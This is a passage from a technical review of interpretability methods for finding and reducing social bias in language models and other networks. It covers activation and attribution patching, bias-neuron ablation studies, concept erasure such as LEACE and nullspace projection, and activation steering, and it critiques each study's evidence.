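However, the total effect includes more than bias. The word "man" implies "he", so a model with no stereotype about nurses (a ratio of exactly 1) would still have a total effect of 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect may help the model match pronouns to nouns. Disabling it could reduce the bias about nurses but also make the model worse at grammar. This is an example of entanglement, in which the parts that produce a bias also support abilities worth keeping.

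### Patching activations and edges

Researchers now call this kind of intervention activation patching. They run the model on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. They can also patch a single edge, the connection that carries one part's output to a particular later part. This changes only what that later part receives.

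Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by one method of counting. Llama-3 8B has 542,257. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient:

effect ≈ ∇L · (a_corrupted − a_clean)

Here L is the measure of bias, ∇L is its gradient with respect to what the later part receives, and the a's are the earlier part's outputs in the two runs. If an output rises by 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.1. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that computing the estimates takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching. This method ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the highest.

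The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, so it can be wrong when the two runs differ a lot. It also fails if the gradient is zero. This happens, for example, when researchers measure how much the patched model's predictions differ from the original model's. That difference is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient at that point is zero for every edge.

### Gradient scores for bias neurons

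Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, introduced the term "social bias neurons" and a way to find them, integrated gap gradients. They asked models to fill in the blank in sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___", and measured the gap G between the probabilities of two groups. They then raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w in m = 20 steps and added up the gradients:

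score = (w / m) × [G′(w/m) + G′(2w/m) + … + G′(w)]

The sum approximates an integral equal to G(w) − G(0), so the score is close to the gap when the neuron works normally minus the gap when it is off. Ranking neurons by this kind of score would have picked the right one in the earlier two-neuron example, where CARE's ranking could fail. But the score measures the effect of each neuron alone, so if two neurons carry the same information and either one is enough to produce the gap, both can score zero.

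For gender and negative adjectives in one model, Liu and colleagues found that disabling the high-scoring neurons reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%. As a control, they disabled an equal number of random neurons, which hardly changed the gap.

They then tested the repair on StereoSet, which compares a stereotyped sentence (girls are more "soft" than boys) with an opposite one ("determined") and a nonsensical one ("fish"). An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence to the opposite one half the time. These are the results for RoBERTa, a model from 2019:

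| Neurons disabled | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers sense to nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Those that widen the gap between groups | 57.4% | 91.4% |
| Those that affect the probability of either group | 53.8% | 30.6% |

The third row looks fairest only because the model could no longer recognise a sensible sentence. Neurons that help a model mention a group are evidently a bad target, while disabling those that respond differently to two groups did little damage.

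The high-scoring neurons were specific to each comparison. For ethnicity in BERT, a similar model, Liu and colleagues found about 15 neurons per comparison. About 11 stayed the same when they reworded the prompts, but on average fewer than one did when they changed the pair of groups or the type of adjective. A repair designed for one pair of groups would therefore probably do little for another.

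### The "us versus them" study

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (October 2026), Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues used edge attribution patching to study whether models continue text about "us" more positively than text about "them". They tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 660 prompts, which combined 165 identities with four sentence openings. One prompt was "Consider yourself liberals. We are so ___". The score was the total probability of happy next words minus that of unhappy ones, with words classified using a published list of ratings.

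For the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the identity with "abc", so both versions of the prompt above contain "we". The method therefore ranks edges by how they respond to the identity and doesn't directly identify edges that distinguish "we" from "they". The next-word scores are also puzzling. If Prama and colleagues applied their formula consistently, all four models were more positive about "them" than about "us" (0.293 versus 0.277 for GPT-2 Small). The expected bias did appear in 30-token continuations, where all four models were more positive about "us".

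The top-ranked edges matter, but most of the behaviour seems to depend on other edges. When the researchers disabled all but the top 30, the score fell by 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Those 30 are fewer than one in a thousand of the edges, so the remaining 14% to 39% of the score suggests that the behaviour is somewhat concentrated in them.

The main experiment replaced the activations on the top 1% of edges with those from the corrupted prompts. A control experiment did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen, highly active edges. In HellaSwag, one of the tests of general ability, a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage.

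| Model | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Patching the top-ranked edges reduced bias two to four times as much as patching random ones. Because both harmed general ability about equally, the comparison is fairly good evidence that the choice of edges matters. SHARPEN's control on a small census network gave a similar ratio, about two and a half.

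The damage was severe, though. HellaSwag has four options per question, so a model that started at 75% and lost 64% of that would score 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall in bias may come from damaging the model.

They conclude that bias is entangled with general language ability, but their control doesn't support this well. They had said that if the two were entangled, changing the top-ranked edges would do more damage than changing random ones. On HellaSwag and a grammar test, the top-ranked edges did more damage in some models and less in others. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, random edges did more damage in all four models. Changing thousands of edges at once seems to break a model regardless of which edges are changed.

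Patching more edges helped mainly in GPT-2 Small, where bias fell by 3.2% with 1% of edges patched and by 14.8% with 10% patched. In GPT-2 Large the reduction grew only from 14.8% to 17.5%, and in the Llama models it hardly changed. Some of the Wikipedia results for these larger interventions look unreliable, because the increases in error for three models end in the same digits (24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63).

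Fine-tuning changed which edges ranked highest, especially in the larger models. After training on the works of Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for "us" prompts, but Llama-2 kept only 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "us" prompts but 84% of those found using both types of prompt. An engineer who relied on a list of top edges would have to make a new one after every update. Some of this instability may be noise. The study doesn't report how much the list changes when the same model is given a different sample of prompts.

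### Fairness Pruning

Three months earlier, in *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about entanglement. They looked for MLP neurons that respond to a change in a protected attribute, using pairs of prompts such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". They scored each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. They then disabled between one and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons.

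They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The bias score for these is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, as a percentage of all questions. In the clear questions, the text does contain the answer. These are the scores for religion in English:

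| Model | Neurons disabled | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, disabling five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on clear ones, and disabling 40 increased it on both. In the larger model, disabling 20 neurons reversed the bias on clear questions.

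Martra and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a sign in their score, which measures how strongly a neuron responds but not whether it raises or lowers bias. Suppose one neuron adds three points to a model's bias and another subtracts two, for a total of one. If both respond equally strongly to religion, they get the same score. Disabling the first changes the bias to −2, disabling the second changes it to 3, and disabling both removes it. The highest-scoring neurons include both kinds, so the effect of disabling them depends on which kind dominates. Edge attribution patching also discards the sign when it ranks edges.

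The models' text also became less biased in some cases and more biased in others. With the same five neurons disabled, Llama-3.2-1B's continuation of a story about a Black man and a police officer changed from a threat to shoot him to a request to search him. But in a story about a Latino family moving house, the neighbours now "started to hate them".

Many of these changes are small enough to be chance. BBQ has 1,200 English questions about religion, half of them ambiguous, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net change of about ten answers out of 600. Martra and colleagues also don't report disabling random neurons, so it is unclear how much disabling any five would change the scores. The shift in the larger model, about 27 answers, is harder to dismiss.

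In the study's best-known result, the smaller model kept 99.49% of its general ability. This figure is an average over five benchmarks and four experiments, which disabled five or 20 neurons. The researchers did not test general ability after disabling 40. Twenty neurons are 0.015% of the model's total, and most models would probably keep nearly all their general ability if any 20 were disabled. The result therefore shows that the intervention did little harm, but not that bias and general ability depend on separate neurons.

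### Why the two studies disagree about entanglement

| | "Us versus them" | Fairness Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts changed | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
| Number changed | 325 to 8,107 (top 1%) | 1 to 40 (at most 0.031%) |
| Intervention | Activations copied from another prompt | Activations set to zero |
| Model sizes | 0.1 to 8 billion parameters | 1 to 3 billion parameters |
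| Measure of bias | Happy and unhappy next words | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Fall in HellaSwag | 7% to 64% | At most 0.2% |
| Random control | Yes | No |

The difference in damage probably comes mostly from the size of the intervention. Prama and colleagues changed hundreds or thousands of connections at once, while Martra and colleagues changed a handful of neurons. Both studies tested ability with HellaSwag, so the choice of test can't explain the difference.

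Many of the top-ranked edges start from an MLP layer, so each one carries the combined output of thousands of neurons. Replacing that output changes everything the layer contributes along the edge, including what is unrelated to bias. So even if bias can't be separated from other abilities by editing edges, it might be separable by editing individual neurons.

The studies use different models and measures of bias, which makes them harder to compare, but the bigger problem here is that neither isolates how entangled bias is with general ability. A better test would disable increasing numbers of either top-ranked or random neurons in the same model, and compare how much ability is lost at each level of bias reduction. The existing results are compatible with bias being no more entangled with general ability than any other behaviour is.

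### Bias neurons in four languages

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026), Gamboa, Feng and Lee disabled more neurons than Fairness Pruning did and used a better score. They applied integrated gap gradients to three instruction-tuned models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Their version keeps the sign of the gap, so it selects neurons that push the model towards the stereotyped answer. They disabled 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, and measured bias with BBQ on a scale from −1 to 1.

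| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Bias fell in all three models, by 22% to 85%. Llama had the largest fall and also the largest loss of knowledge, about ten points. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be more entangled with knowledge in Llama, but the intervention may also have disturbed that model more. The loss of knowledge makes the 85% figure harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would also have a bias score of about zero.

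The score is also flawed because it averages the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased at the start, so almost any disturbance would tend to lower it. A second method, which disables neurons that are active mainly for text expressing one kind of bias, serves as a rough check on this. It reduced bias by only 20% in Llama, 1% in Gemma and 5% in Olmo, and for German in Llama it increased bias from 0.21 to 0.30. As in Fairness Pruning, a neuron's response to biased text poorly predicted its effect on biased answers.

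Each language mostly had its own neurons. Gamboa and colleagues listed 500 neurons for each language and found that any two lists shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their neurons. English and Chinese shared the most in Llama, and Chinese and Filipino shared the least in Olmo. Two such lists would share only about 0.1% by chance, so the languages still have a common core of neurons. Martra and colleagues found a similar overlap in the Llama models, where the English and Spanish lists shared about 23% to 33% of their neurons.

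Gamboa and colleagues suggest that models represent bias differently in languages with less training data. However, the Filipino prompts they used to find neurons covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the prompts in the other three languages covered seven kinds of bias. This difference could explain some of the low overlap between the neurons found for Filipino and those found for the other languages.

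The effect of disabling neurons also varied by language. In Olmo, bias fell by 56% in Filipino and 45% in Chinese, but by only 10% in English and 5% in German. The test questions again differed between languages, and the German ones covered only gender. The study compares lists of neurons but doesn't disable one language's neurons and test the model in another, which would show more directly whether a fix made in English works in other languages.

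### Whether the best place to edit is where the behaviour is

Finding where a model produces a behaviour doesn't necessarily show where to change it, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found for facts in 2023. The study used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. When the researchers added noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones raised the probability again.

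*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, helps to choose which layer to edit. Each test edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and this was repeated for 652 facts at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that engineers normally edit, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

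There was little variation to explain, however, because edits in every layer except the last achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible change. When edits work almost everywhere, no localisation method can add much. They probably work this widely because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that optimised edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. Similarly, CARE could repair a small network by changing the wrong neuron.

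These results apply less to ablation. An optimised edit can cancel the bias by adding a new signal at any of many places in the model. Setting a neuron to zero only removes its contribution, so the choice of neuron should matter more. The controls fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that disabling random neurons did almost nothing, and Prama and colleagues found that patching random edges reduced bias much less than patching top-ranked ones. Localisation therefore seems much more useful to someone who wants to disable part of a model than to someone who is free to retrain it.

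Even when disabling a part changes a behaviour, that part may not have the role that researchers give it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in June 2026 on attention heads that three models use for simple tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. He separated four kinds of evidence:

- Disabling the head damages the task.
- A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
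- Restoring the activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving the activation into a different prompt transfers the task.

One head in the model Qwen passed the first three tests for adding and subtracting times, and restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. It did not clearly pass the transfer test. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, and nothing specific to addition. None of the other heads he tested for transfer clearly passed either.

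A "gender bias head" could fail in the same way. Even if disabling it changes a model's answers about nurses, the head might be carrying general information about the sentence, and a repair based on it might not work on differently worded prompts. Quirke's results don't settle this, because he didn't study bias and ran the full transfer test on only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task. His checks also don't rule out that the method misses some real transfers. He tested only attention heads, whereas Fairness Pruning and the multilingual study disabled MLP neurons.

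## Removing a protected attribute from internal representations

Disabling neurons one at a time works poorly when several of them carry the same information. Suppose two neurons in a hidden layer are both one unit more active for men than for women. If an engineer turns off either one, later layers can still read sex from the other. The engineer can instead treat the layer's activations as a vector x and remove its component along a direction v of length 1:

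x′ = x − (v · x)v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). This removes the two neurons' sum, which carries the information about sex, and keeps their difference, which doesn't. Turning off one neuron is the special case in which v points along that neuron's axis.

### Nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learn the directions from activations labelled with the protected attribute. For two groups, their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

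1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the activations.
2. Remove every activation's component along the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier gives everyone the same score. What remains lies in the classifier's "nullspace".
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing the larger group.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each partly predict the group. The method targets linear classifiers because the last layer of most networks is linear. If no linear classifier can predict sex from the activations that enter this layer, the layer can't base its score on sex.

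Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

Each round of projection also removes a dimension that may hold other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the relationships between other words less.

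### Equal means and LEACE

There is a mathematical reason why the means matter so much. Let X be an activation and Z the group it belongs to. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant predictor exactly when every group has the same mean:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i

This holds for all convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise. Under such a loss, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction never raises the expected loss. For a linear classifier, that average is the prediction at the group's mean. If all the group means are equal, the averaging gives everyone the same prediction, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference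 to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- x is the original activation, r(x) is the edited one, and μ is the mean over everyone.
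- W = (ΣXX^½)⁺ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. ΣXX is their covariance matrix.
- P = (WΣXZ)(WΣXZ)⁺ projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with group. ΣXZ is the covariance between activations and group labels.
- The sign ⁺ means the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one.

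The formula centres and whitens the activation, keeps only the part that varies with group, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original.

Suppose two groups of equal size have means (2, 1) and (0, 1), which differ only along the first axis. The overall mean μ is then (1, 1). If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE turns (x1, x2) into (1, x2), and both groups then have mean (1, 1). Affine concept editing, which researchers have tested on hiring decisions, similarly moves one component to a neutral value. If the coordinates are correlated, LEACE replaces x1 with 1 + k(x2 − 1), where k is their covariance divided by the variance of x2. With k = 0.5, the point (5, 3) becomes (2, 3). LEACE thus keeps the part of x1 that x2 predicts, which a plain projection would discard.

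### What later layers can still recover

In another example, group A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so it identifies the group. A later layer can recover the group with only two ReLU neurons, because ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) is 2 for group A and 0 for group B. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a similar example with two points per group.

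The example also shows that the theorem applies to loss, not accuracy. A linear rule can classify three of the four points correctly, which is 75% accuracy. But it can't beat a constant predictor on cross-entropy loss, because the penalty for the one wrong point outweighs the gain from the other three.

This kind of leakage is common in real networks. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network could still recover a word's gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of celebrities. Linear classifiers trained to recover the erased attribute in new photographs had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

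Nonlinear erasure methods have improved quickly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that after applying the best earlier methods to BERT, race or gender could still be detected with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, which trains a series of small networks to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence, brought detection close to chance.

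Removing a protected attribute also removes useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods on the task of predicting people's professions from short biographies. When gender could be detected with only about 56% accuracy, which is near chance, profession accuracy was 56% or 61% with Obliviator, depending on whether it had access to the profession labels, and about 74% with Simai and colleagues' method. Their method trains an encoder to produce activations that are independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original activations from these plus the person's gender. This trains the encoder to keep all the information except gender.

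Their proof that this removes gender completely assumes perfect reconstruction, perfect independence, and that everything else in the activation is unrelated to gender. The last assumption is false for biographies, because some professions employ mostly women and others mostly men. Near-chance detection is therefore good evidence that the classifiers they tried can barely detect gender, but it doesn't guarantee that every other classifier would fail too.

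### Decoding, use and unfairness

A classifier may be able to decode race from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use race in its decisions. Showing that the model uses race requires an intervention that changes its output. Even then, the use may be legitimate, and judging whether it is unfair requires a view about what the task should depend on.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that information about demographic groups could be read from Mistral-7B's activations but had little effect on its answers. He compared the model's activations for 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus, with the groups' real answers to opinion surveys. In some attention heads, the distances between groups correlated with the distances between their real answers, at up to 0.63. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.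 A linear classifier that read a single head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, where a relation between concepts could be read from directions that only weakly affected the next word.

Medical imaging raises the same problem. According to *Reading Race* (2021), networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95, while predicting it from the patient's diagnoses alone gives at most 0.61. This does not show that a network trained to detect disease relies on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plotted one such network's activations and found that they encoded sex clearly and race less prominently, but found no obvious pattern by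 either in its outputs. A visual check could miss a small effect. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that single-disease networks learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. If a network doesn't use race, even erasing race completely from its activations will not change its decisions.

A model can have a legitimate use for a protected attribute, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "Maria phoned John because she was late", gender shows that "she" is Maria. But a system that fails to link "she" to a surgeon because most surgeons are men is using gender to apply a stereotype. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found systematic bias of this kind in three systems in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and the bias correlated with the share of women in each occupation. Erasing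 gender from the activations could remove the stereotype, but the system would also lose the information it needs for the sentence about Maria. Similarly, a medical model that interprets blood tests needs the patient's sex because normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women.

### Erasing too much and too little

Erasure can also remove information that merely correlates with the protected attribute. In the earlier lending example, men have more savings than women on average. If a layer contained only each applicant's savings, LEACE would have just one direction to remove. It would give every applicant the same value, and the lender could no longer tell who was likely to repay.

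He and colleagues proved a more general version of this conflict and tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A chest tube is not a protected attribute in the usual sense, but the mathematics is the same. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

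Suppose a linear detector's score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. The detector must therefore either lose its ability to separate collapsed lungs from healthy ones, or give people with the same diagnosis different average scores depending on whether they have a tube.

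LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network still detected them almost as well as before (0.897, compared with 0.918), so LEACE had mostly hidden the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

The alternative from He and colleagues makes the means equal within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. With this version, the linear detector's AUC was 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect as after LEACE. Choosing between the two versions resembles choosing between statistical parity and equalised odds. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly related, the alternative helped only with the strongly related pairs.

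The same distinction explains why linear erasure can reduce bias but lose much of the benefit when the classifier is refitted. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. This reduced the gap between men and women in true positive rates, combined over all professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE had made the mean activations equal for men and women overall, but not within professions such as nursing, and the refitted classifier could use these differences.

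### Reducing stereotypes while keeping recognition

An ideal debiasing method would stop a model from treating nurses as women by default but leave it able to recognise "Maria" as a woman's name. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B. They used 523 prompts, each with eight items for the model to label, across five tasks. Two tasks measured recognition by matching names to a race or a gender, and two measured stereotypes by matching professions to a race or a gender. The fifth matched professions to the level of education they require.

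Shan and Mueller edited the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. In each layer, they disabled either the 100 features with the largest estimated effect on the answers or the 100 that correlated most strongly with a demographic label. For race and gender, they measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and an even split.

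Disabling the features with the largest effect on gender–name answers reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1% and improved name recognition by 0.8%. The equivalent edit for race reduced bias by 34.2% but also reduced name recognition by 2.1%. Choosing features by correlation worked much worse for race, where one such edit reduced name accuracy by 14.5% with little improvement in bias. It worked better for education, where disabling the correlated features reduced bias by 30.7%. Disabling the features with the largest effect on education answers increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything.

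Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. The race result gives this some support, but, as with SHARPEN, measuring bias by divergence makes the reductions look larger than they are. The 34% reduction in divergence means that the answers moved about a fifth of the way towards an even split, and the 6% reduction means that they moved about 3% of the way. Race bias also increased for some jobs, including janitors and carpenters. The study has no control with randomly chosen features.

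It is also odd that disabling the features with the largest estimated effect on name answers barely changed those answers. Other features may carry the same information, or the gradient-based estimates may be wrong. Shan and Mueller report that the features responded mainly to formal and technical language, which they think the model associates with particular groups. If so, the edit may have worked by weakening this association, without changing how the model represents race or gender.

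### When more awareness of race reduces bias

Making a model less aware of race could increase its bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. Alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when the model was asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking black people to guilt or weapons. But on indirect tasks, such as pairing the words "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver", alignment increased stereotyped answers from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

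Their explanation is that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so its training against racism has no effect. To test this, they copied activations from the smaller Llama 3 8B into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model made "colour" the more likely answer, while those from the base model were nearly neutral. When the indirect tasks used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", only 38.5% of the aligned 70B model's answers were stereotyped.

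The strongest evidence comes from interventions on the aligned 8B model, which initially gave stereotyped answers 97.3% of the time. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced this rate to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial reduced the rate to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and also reduced biased answers to BBQ questions from 46.5% to 26.4%.

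How worrying this is depends on what counts as bias. If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may not reflect an association between Black people and guns. Sun, Mao and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it is a weaker guide to how the model would treat a Black job applicant. They also tested adding information about race, not erasing it. Their results raise the possibility that erasure might increase bias in a model whose safeguards depend on recognising race, but they don't show that it would.

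### The case for erasure

The leakage tests may be stricter than most uses of erasure require. They train a new classifier to detect any remaining information about the attribute, whereas a model's own later layers learned to use the attribute in its original form. This would fit the biography results, where bias fell much further with the original classifier than with the refitted one.

Belrose and colleagues argue that networks seem to encode many features linearly, so nonlinear methods may be unnecessary. To test this, they applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase information about parts of speech. LLaMA-7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, but did not change when they removed the same number of random directions. Linear erasure can therefore have a large effect on a model that relies on the erased information. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge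 that a model trained with these edits in place might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

Nonlinear erasure can also make decisions fairer, and how much useful information it removes seems to depend on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator narrowed the gap between African American and Standard American English in how often a classifier judged text to be positive. It also preserved more useful information in newer language models than in BERT. When given profession labels, it erased gender from DeepSeek-LLM-7B's activations for biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy. They take this as a sign that much of the trade-off comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, rather than from an unavoidable link between the two.

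The warning in *Aligned but Blind* applies mainly to general-purpose models, which need to recognise race to detect racist requests. A network that only scores loan applications doesn't need to do this, so its bigger risk is the one in the savings example, where erasing sex also erases information about who will repay.

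## Editing activations compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An employer who wants a language model to screen applicants fairly will probably try an anti-bias prompt or fine-tuning first. Editing activations is worthwhile only if it reduces bias more than these simpler methods do, or does less damage.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Steering adds the same vector to every activation at a chosen place in the model. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, write it as

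a ← a + λa*

The steering vector a* is the average activation on examples of the desired behaviour minus the average on examples of the opposite behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so it doesn't bring two groups' activations closer together. It can still reduce bias by pushing the model towards a different way of answering, such as choosing "unknown" when a question contains no evidence.

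Projection, described in the previous section, sets everyone's component along a direction to zero. Affine concept editing sets it to a neutral value instead. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, do this at each layer as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations for each group.
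2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the component of each group's average along u, and call the midpoint between them b.
4. For every token of a new prompt, move the activation's component along u to b:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose a layer has two neurons with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the average activations are (8, 7) for one group and (2, 3) for the other. The difference is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The components of the two averages along u are 10.4 and 3.6, so b is 7. An applicant whose activation is (12, 6) has a component of 12, which is 5 more than b. The edit subtracts 5u, or (3, 4), which changes the activation to (9, 2).

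Projection would subtract 12u and leave (4.8, −3.6), whose component along u is zero. Both groups' average components along u are far from zero, so later layers would receive an activation unlike those they normally process. This may be why projection left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in Karvonen and Marks's early trials.

This kind of affine concept editing doesn't fully erase the attribute. In the example, the group averages become about (6.0, 4.3) and (4.0, 5.7). They are closer together but not equal, because dividing by the standard deviations turned u away from the line between the averages. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier could still detect the group. The edit therefore works only if the model's decisions don't depend much on the information that remains.

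### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring tests

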